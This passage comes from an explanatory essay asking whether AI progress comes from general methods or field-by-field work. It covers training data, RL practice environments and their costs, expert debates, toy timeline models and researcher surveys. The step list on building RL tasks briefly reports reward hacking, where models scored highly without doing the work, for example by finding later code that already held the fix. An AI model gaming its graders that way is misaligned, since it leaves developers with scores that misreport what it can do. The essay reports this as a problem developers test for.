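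A developer who left out all these changes might not be able to train a large Transformer, and would then lose the 352-fold gain as well. The percentages therefore don't show that two ideas produced nearly all of the gains. But most of the small improvements are as general as the large ones. For example, a method that keeps training stable works for text about both case law and chemistry.

### Better text

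Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, which may be their most serious omission. Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host, and his co-author Han tested data and design together in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models using combinations of recipe and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

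Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44 times. But Patel and Han report a combined gain of 1.57 times per year, which compounds to only about 15 times over six years. Either the gains overlap or the measurements are noisy, so the relative contributions of text and recipes are less certain than they look.

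It is also unclear whether better text counts as a general method or as many separate solutions. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 collection draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained program to predict which text will improve a model. Running that program requires no knowledge of law or medicine, so this is mostly a general method. One collection in the study was assembled field by field from medical papers, computer code, legal opinions, patents and other sources. It did worse than the 2019 collection, perhaps because such material helps little with everyday questions in English. Patel and Han expect it to do better in larger models.

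Beren Millidge gives a more piecemeal account of the gains in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that growth in compute doesn't explain, because most of them come from data. According to Epoch AI's summary of his evidence, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. A general technique can then be used to improve specific skills. The same software can generate practice questions about tax or kidneys, but someone has to decide which the model needs more of.

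### A common unit for different improvements

A calculator helps a model with sums and step-by-step reasoning helps it with puzzles, so comparing the two requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Suppose a model trained with compute C answers 40% of a set of questions correctly, and 55% once it has a calculator. The researchers estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach 55% without the calculator. The gain is C′/C, so if the model would need five times the compute, the gain is 5.

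They applied this to improvements that developers could make after pretraining. The examples are old, but they show how one can tell a broad improvement from a narrow one:

| Improvement | Where it helped most | Where it helped less |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, including a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | No significant gain in translation, although the model had a translation tool |
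| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 67 at joining letters from different words | About 9 on some maths tests, less on others |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | Over 67 in mathematics | About 5 in science and engineering more widely |
| Training on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions | No gain on many language tests |

Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test is less useful than five times the compute, because extra compute usually improves most other abilities too. Training on human preferences, in the last row of the table, is a clear example. It improved instruction-following more than any affordable increase in compute could have at the time, but it did nothing for many other skills.

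Step-by-step reasoning was the broadest of these methods. It needed no extra training and did not specialise the model for any particular task, though it made each answer up to ten times as expensive. Companies later trained models to reason this way. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

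Most of the improvements took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. This figure leaves out human labour, the resource that matters most for the piecemeal view. People have to spend time cleaning scientific text, and they may have to start again for historical text.

### How a developer teaches a model a profession

Today much of the field-specific work goes into practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, in an article for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who make or use such tasks. For a company that wants its model to do a financial analyst's work, the process would look roughly like this:

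1. The company hires analysts who know which parts of the job matter and what a good result looks like. According to the interviewees, finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work.
2. Engineers build an environment, a simulated workplace in which the model can act. It might be a copy of a financial data terminal with realistic menus and figures.
3. The analysts write tasks. Each has an instruction, such as "find the annual growth rate of these companies' revenue over five years", and a grader that scores the result. If a company's revenue rose from $100 million to $161 million, the grader looks for 10%.
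4. The team checks whether the model can earn a high score without doing the work, which people call reward hacking. In programming tasks, for example, models have looked up later versions of the code that already contained the repair. It usually takes many rounds to make a grader robust.
5. The team adjusts the difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at the start.
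6. The model attempts each task many times during reinforcement learning.
7. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the team may replace the task with a harder one.

A task's difficulty matters because common training methods compare a model's attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, so training favours what the successful attempts did. If all eight fail, they all score the average and the model learns nothing from them.

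The grader can be another language model that compares a report with a list of requirements, which extends the method to tasks that have no single right answer. Developers can also save the best attempts and train a model to imitate them, especially when a reliable grader is hard to build.

Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check. The interviewees now see the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said that companies choose tasks that are valuable and easy to measure. Choosing tasks this way would produce rapid gains in those jobs even if the training barely carried over to others.

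### What the practice costs

Barber and Denain heard these prices from their interviewees, except for the simple website copy, which comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the ordinary price |
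| Contract with a supplier | often six or seven figures a quarter |

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion spent only on tasks would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. The real number is probably lower, because part of the money would go to environments and exclusive rights. By comparison, the NVIDIA team that beat the human contestants at a programming olympiad had collected 22,000 problems for that one field.

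Some suppliers expect companies to buy fewer and better tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that mass-produced tasks are less varied and give weaker feedback than tasks engineers build by hand. Mechanize has an interest in this conclusion because it sells hand-built tasks, but its argument about cost is reasonable. It estimates that a company spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, which is more than most tasks cost to write. If this is right, a company that saves money by buying worse tasks would waste a larger sum on compute.

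Most of the money still goes to compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. But we can't infer the causes of progress from how much each input costs. A $500 grader may be what makes $2,400 of compute useful. Compute is general in the sense that the company could use it for anything, but if the company uses it to train a model in financial analysis, the resulting skill may not help with nursing.

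SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, about 18 months of OpenAI's progress came from post-training alone. The company also used much more compute for reinforcement learning in that time. Supporters of the general-method view can therefore attribute the gains to compute, while supporters of the piecemeal view can attribute them to the tasks the models practised. We can't tell from the scores what the same compute would have achieved if the models had practised in half as many fields.

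### Why models need lessons in Excel

Three well-known people in AI have argued that this work shows the limits of current models' generality. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, takes the mildest position. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he accepts that language models are much more general than earlier systems, because they learned from public web pages on almost every subject. But developers have now used nearly all the open information on the web. To improve a model in a particular programming language or a narrow area of medicine, researchers may have to find or generate suitable text, remove poor and duplicate passages and rephrase the rest. To teach it to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated websites.

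Ng notes that people have read far less text and practised far less than AI models, but can adapt to a wider range of tasks. He still expects rapid progress because he thinks many piecemeal improvements can add up quickly, especially since models generalise to some extent.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argues that it is pointless for companies to teach models Excel and web browsing in advance if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He concludes from the companies' spending that they expect models to go on generalising poorly.

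One of Patel's examples is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of immune cell or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small judgements. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each judgement.

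The example describes well what a general learner would add, but the argument from spending is weaker. Companies might buy Excel tasks even if models could learn Excel on the job, because teaching a skill once is cheaper than having millions of copies learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but replies that most jobs also depend on knowledge of a particular company. That is true, but it means that buying Excel tasks is poor evidence about how well models would learn company-specific knowledge.

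Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, explained in an interview with Patel (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*) why the piecemeal work appears at this stage. Developers didn't have to choose the data for pretraining, because they used everything, but they do have to choose it for reinforcement learning. He had heard that every company has teams that keep making new environments, and he suspects they often take ideas from the benchmarks on which they want to do well.

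Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like the first, only more so. This would explain why a model could do well in a contest but keep bringing back the previous bug each time a user asked it to fix a new one.

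His account fits the gap between scores and everyday usefulness, but he offered it as a possible explanation and did not test it. His example comes from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. Patel (2026) made a similar distinction in *The sample efficiency black hole*. He thought that developers had greatly widened and improved the training data over the past few years, while models had made little obvious progress in learning from less data.

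### Would enough tasks produce a general skill?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the main reply in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said the environments were not meant to teach every skill. He compared them with the text that OpenAI used to train its early models, which he saw being built. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and didn't do very well on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and gained abilities that nobody had taught it. For example, it could roughly predict the next price in a list of house sizes and prices.

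Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to programming and are now adding many other kinds of task. He expects models to generalise more as the variety of tasks grows, and says they already apply skills learned on tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't.

The transfer experiments give him some support, since practice at an arithmetic game improved a model's answers to science questions. But the comparison with web text is open to doubt because practice tasks may be less varied. Millions of people filled the web with writing about whatever interested them, and developers got that variety almost for free. Practice tasks cost hundreds of dollars each, and companies buy them for jobs they expect to sell. A million tasks about spreadsheets and customer records might be less varied than a few thousand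 web pages. One founder also told Barber and Denain that practice on mathematics tasks improved other abilities less than practice on some other kinds of task.

Patel asked Amodei why companies would teach models to use Slack if the models could learn such skills while working. Amodei answered that teaching that particular skill was not the goal, but he admitted that a puzzle remained, since models read trillions of words in pretraining and people don't. He suggested that pretraining gives models some of what evolution gave people, and that the closest thing to a person learning on the job is a model learning from a long document or conversation.

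If Amodei is right, each new profession should need fewer training tasks than the last, because the model will have more general skill to apply, whereas if Patel and Sutskever are right, the hundredth profession should need about as many as the tenth. A developer could test this by training copies of one model on 5, 50 and 500 kinds of work, giving each copy the same total number of tasks, and then comparing how much practice each needs to learn a job new to all of them.

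### One recipe, many fields

This method is only partly general. Companies can start from the same pretrained model and use much the same training procedure for finance, law and programming. But they need new experts, tasks and graders for each, much as people had to fill MYCIN's empty program with new rules for each field.

MYCIN's specialists had to state the rules they used, which people often find very hard, whereas an analyst who writes a grader only has to describe a correct result, and the model learns how to produce it. This is closer to AlphaGo Zero, which needed the rules and the score but no advice about strategy. In fields where people recognise good work easily but can't explain how they do it, this could save a lot of labour.

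People may also do less of this work in future. Patel and Han mention AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in pretraining data came from the kind of trial and error that an automated researcher could do. If AI systems could write and check tasks for a new profession by themselves, developers would still add fields one at a time, but each field could need almost no human work. The piecemeal view would then still describe the training, but it would no longer describe the human labour, which was the subject of the comparison with theorems.

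Outsiders can currently see only parts of the process. Companies build some environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret, and suppliers often don't know whether a customer uses their tasks for reinforcement learning or as examples to imitate. Epoch AI found too little public information about post-training compute to estimate how fast it is growing. Amodei says Anthropic sees steady gains from reinforcement learning across a wide variety of tasks, but Patel pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for it comparable to the one for pretraining. Such a scaling law would be most useful if it also covered performance in professions for which the company had written no tasks.

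## What does each view imply for forecasts?

AI will take much longer to learn to do the work of every profession if the hundredth needs as much preparation as the tenth than if it needs less. As a toy model of the difference, suppose machines need 100 abilities to do all the work people do. The number is invented, and real abilities don't come in neat units, but other numbers give a similar pattern.

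### One wait or a hundred

In the piecemeal version of the model, each ability needs its own solution. The wait for each averages 20 years, and the waits don't affect one another. They are exponentially distributed, which means that a missing ability always has the same chance of arriving in the coming year (here about 5%), however long people have worked on it. While all 100 are missing, the first takes 20/100 of a year on average, or about ten weeks. When k are missing, the next takes 20/k years. The expected wait for the last one is therefore

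20 × (1/100 + 1/99 + ... + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 104 years

In the general-method version, one method brings all 100 abilities at once, and the wait for it averages 20 years.

| Expected wait for | 100 separate solutions | One general method |
|---|---|---|
| the 1st ability | 10 weeks | 20 years |
| the 50th | 14 years | 20 years |
| the 90th | 45 years | 20 years |
| the 99th | 84 years | 20 years |
| the 100th | 104 years | 20 years |

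In the piecemeal version, half the abilities would arrive in 14 years and the last about 90 years after that. People who saw the first half arrive might expect the rest in only another 14 years.

The forecasts also differ in certainty. With one method, the chance of having all the abilities within 20 years is 63%, and the chance of having none after 40 years is 14%. With separate solutions, the chance of having them all within 20 years is practically zero, and the last ability has an 80% chance of arriving between years 76 and 137. So someone who expects a single undiscovered method to account for most progress should give a wide range of dates, including some very early ones.

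If abilities share some causes, the results fall in between. If the abilities fall into ten groups of ten, and one method solves each group, the expected wait for all of them is about 59 years. If each ability still needs its own solution, but a general method arrives after 20 years on average and cuts the remaining waits to an average of 2 years, the expected total is at most about 30 years. The shared cause could be a training method, or it could be AI systems that do AI research, if they sped up work on everything else.

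A single slow ability can undo most of the time saved by a general method. Suppose one method brings 99 abilities after an average of 20 years, but the last, perhaps a plumber's manual dexterity, needs separate work that averages 100 years. The expected wait for all 100 is then about 103 years, almost the same as with 100 separate solutions. A late date for full automation is therefore compatible with either view.

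The model also assumes that the general method is no harder to find than the solution for one ability, which tilts the comparison in the general method's favour. The critic of 2013 thought that finding an algorithm for every problem was a very different job from solving the problems one by one. If finding the general method took 104 years on average, the two forecasts for the last ability would be the same. The general-method view therefore implies that abilities will arrive together, but not necessarily soon.

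### Hanson's estimate, field by field

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky about sudden AI progress, made a forecast in 2012 that suits the piecemeal view. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and had just returned to a conference on probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson says he asked a few people with 20 years in the field how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance from where it started to human-level ability. They said about 5–10%, without noticeable acceleration, which was also his own guess.

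A field that covers 10% of the distance in 20 years needs another 180 years at the same speed, and one that covers 5% needs another 380. Hanson concluded that there was probably "at least a century to go", and maybe a great many centuries.

He went on asking specialists until 2017. These are some of their answers:

| Field | Who answered | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
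| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | none |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | none |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | not given |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | not given |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | already past human level at the start | not given |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | faster |
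| Early vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | slower |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | faster in the last five years |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | not given |

Hanson wanted each field judged as people had conceived it 20 years earlier. Otherwise, he argued, one could define fields in hindsight around whatever had gone well. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives equal weight to fields that may turn out not to matter.

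Several of these forecasts now look much too long. Cardie's answer implied another 80 years for language and Kautz's another 180. By 2025, a general model could translate into some languages better than people could. Language models also tutor students, explain their answers in plain words (though not always accurately) and solve ARC's grid puzzles, which call for a kind of analogical reasoning. The demonstration that impressed Hanson most in 2012 was a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges found 26.7% of its sentences true, and 7.9% both relevant and worth mentioning. General models can now describe much more complicated videos, along with doing many other tasks.

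Robots have become better at grasping, but none has publicly matched a person's dexterity with the whole range of ordinary household objects. The fields that did jump ahead together were mostly those where language models and related models could be applied, as one would expect if abilities come in groups.

Hanson's calculation also assumes a constant rate of progress. If the distance covered doubled every four years instead, a field that had come 5% of the way would need only about 17 more years, not 380. Nobody can measure the distance to human-level ability, so it is hard to tell whether an answer of 5% reflects the field's progress or the respondent's mood.

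AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, applied the same calculation to two sets of answers. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's specialists but only 36 years for the researchers in its own 2016 survey. Experience seems to explain part of the difference. Answers from people with at least 20 years in their field implied 142 years, though there were only eight such people, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24. Veterans would report a slower average speed than newcomers if most of the progress was recent, and 67% of the 2016 respondents said that progress was accelerating.

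The 2016 answers also depended on how broadly people defined their field. Answers from those who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied 32 years, and answers from those who named a narrower field such as robotics implied 44. AI Impacts found this odd, since human-level machine learning should include human-level performance in the narrower fields. The difference is weak evidence, because it is small and the two groups as reported add up to more people than the total.

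The calculation also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. In the toy model's piecemeal version, the median ability arrives after 14 years and the last after 104, so a forecast for the typical field is little help in predicting when machines could do everything.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has also asked researchers directly when machines will outperform people at everything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey worded the question in two ways.

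One group of 1,714 people estimated when there would be what the survey calls high-level machine intelligence, when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answers were about the full automation of labour, which the survey defined as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt.

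Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are when the average curve reaches 50%. Respondents answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates below for that survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on it.

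| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These dates make little sense together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. A consistent person would give occupations the same date as tasks or an earlier one.

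The gap between tasks and occupations also appears in the median individual answers, so it isn't an effect of averaging. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among respondents asked instead for the chance within 20 years, the median was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the 2016 survey, with a median of 100 years for occupations when the median for tasks was 40.

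One possible explanation is that each question brings a different view of AI progress to mind. "Every task" suggests a single very capable machine, so people may estimate when someone will invent it. Before answering the occupations question, people estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. The question's wording also allows a different machine for each job. Someone who has just considered these jobs separately may imagine a long series of inventions and give the date of the last one.

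The sizes of the gaps fit this reading fairly well. Although the gap has shrunk, all three surveys put the occupations date about four times as far in the future as the tasks date. In the toy model, needing eleven separate solutions instead of one also makes the 50% date about four times as far away. But there is no evidence that respondents reasoned this way, and many other habits of thought could produce the same ratio.

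Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they list some more ordinary possible explanations. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have ignored the instructions and estimated when employers would actually replace workers. Others may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks. Portfolio reports that the latest survey's researchers can't fully explain the gap either.

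Physical work probably doesn't explain everything. When people named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, sport and media (39). Most of these jobs involve little manual skill.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, classifies the gap as a framing effect, in which a question's wording changes people's answers. But it describes the tasks question as being about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", when the question actually covered every task. The gap is puzzling because the difference between most professions and all of them could have explained a long delay, but only if the question had covered most professions.

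The survey assigned its questions at random, so the gap probably doesn't come from two camps of researchers who happened to receive different questions. If the two views explain the gap, similar people must switch between them depending on the wording. But there may also be camps. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of people thought it almost impossible that every occupation would be automated, and another thought it almost certain. Answers about tasks were less divided.

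AI Impacts could test these explanations by giving both groups the same assumption about science and having half of each group consider specific jobs before answering. If considering jobs moved the forecast date for tasks by decades, the gap would probably come from going through cases one at a time. If the gap remained, people must interpret "task" and "occupation" differently.

The forecast people report depends on which question they quote. Adamczewski found that they have quoted the date from the question about tasks far more often. He combined both sets of answers into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This avoids choosing whichever date is convenient. But if the answers come from two different views of progress, a date in the middle may fit neither.

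The public shows a similar split between general milestones and particular jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Anthropic in which 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and over half. People who expect spectacular progress therefore don't necessarily expect AI to be able to do most of their own work. The two expectations are consistent, because a machine could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run a nursery.

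### Trend lines and lists of unsolved problems

Forecasters who hold the general-method view usually extrapolate a single broad measure, such as Epoch's capabilities index or METR's time horizons. Suppose AI systems can do tasks that take people eight hours, and that this length doubles every four months. After two years, or six doublings, it would reach 512 hours, about three months of full-time work. Tentative extrapolations reported in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly suggest that AI systems could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

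AI research is also the occupation with the most evidence of change. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday in November 2026. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, so this doesn't mean that AI did 85% of the useful work. Computing is also where AI companies have the most data, the best automatic checks and the strongest reason to try automating work, so changes in AI research may be a poor guide to changes in occupations such as nursing.

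Extrapolating a trend requires a reason to expect it to continue and a reason to think the measure covers the abilities in question. Growing compute is part of the first reason. The second is harder to establish because most tests consist of work that a computer can score. If the tests leave out an ability that develops slowly, scores can rise for years without showing when machines will have that ability.

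Other forecasters begin with what AI can't do. A typical list contains six research problems:

- **Hierarchical planning:** breaking a large task such as moving house into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones still, while adjusting the plan when something goes wrong.
- **Continual learning:** learning from experience after training has ended. Most models now keep the same parameters for every user, however often someone corrects them.
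- **Learning from video:** video has no natural units like words, and predicting every pixel wastes effort on details that don't matter.
- **Data efficiency:** learning from a few examples, as people often do.
- **Generalisation:** coping with situations unlike those in training.
- **Reliability:** being right 99.99% of the time in jobs where 90% is useless.

Forecasters who work from a list of unsolved problems tend to think AGI is unlikely within five or ten years, and some refuse to guess beyond that because nobody can predict when a discovery will happen. They don't use rising test scores to estimate when someone will solve continual learning, or conclude from slow progress so far that it will take centuries.

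Even forecasters who decline to name a date make an assumption about whether the problems are separate. If each of the six problems takes ten years on average and they are independent, the chance of solving all of them within ten years is about 6%, compared with 63% if a single discovery that also takes ten years on average solves them all. Some of the six look connected. A model that learns on the job gets only a few examples of each new thing, so continual learning requires data efficiency. Better generalisation would probably improve reliability, because many failures happen in unfamiliar situations.

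Some items on a list also go out of date before others. The steep rise in scores on ARC's video games during 2026 suggests some progress on generalisation and data efficiency, unless practice on similar games explains it. It is much less clear that anyone has solved continual learning over months of ordinary work.

The 2023 survey shows how far off separate forecasts for separate problems can be. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years, prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 22, and solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems in 27. Less than three years later, AI had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture with a proof that Gowers thought good enough for a top journal. Someone who had followed the general trend in AI might have been less surprised by this, but the trend alone would not have shown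 that AI would prove such theorems before it could wire a house.

People can also think that AGI needs a breakthrough and still expect it soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews carried out in October 2026. About 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% that current methods are enough, and 26% that they might be. Yet 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have held both opinions. The sample is small, but the combination is reasonable for someone who thinks the breakthrough is close.

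### Would a general method cause a sudden jump?

The toy model assumes that the general method delivers all 100 abilities on one day. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines whether anything like this is likely. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. Computer chess, for example, made a jump of just over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in any technology. AI Impacts had verified about five such jumps, though its search was incomplete.

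Of the arguments for a jump, the "one algorithm" argument bears most directly on general methods. If intelligence rests on a simple idea, people might discover it in very few steps, perhaps one, and each step would be huge. Supporters point out that evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly. Some also suspect that the mental moves needed for Go are nearly enough for a large class of intellectual work.

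AI Impacts considered the argument weak because people have invented many simple things, but large jumps have been rare. To be convinced, it would need strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple for an invention, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

If there is one general method, the forecast also depends on whether people already have it. If they don't, its discovery might cause a jump in progress. If today's methods are already general and mainly need more hardware, progress should be fairly smooth, because companies add hardware gradually. The Transformer is a general method that had a gradual effect, since its advantage over older networks grew with scale.

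How suddenly a general method would improve AI's abilities is therefore a separate question from how soon it would do so, and evidence against a sudden jump is not evidence that those abilities are far off. An undiscovered algorithm could cause a jump in 2028 or in 2090. A known method could reach the same abilities by 2030 through steady growth, or some problem could delay it for decades.

Piecemeal progress can also have effects that arrive late and suddenly. Suppose each job needs ten of the 100 abilities, chosen at random. When machines have 50 of the abilities, they can do fewer than one job in a thousand. With 75 they can do about 5% of the jobs, with 90 a third, and with 95 more than half. Almost no jobs would disappear during the first half of the progress and many would during the last quarter, even if the abilities arrived at a steady rate. In practice the change would be less abrupt,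 because people can use a machine for the parts of a job it does well and do the rest themselves.
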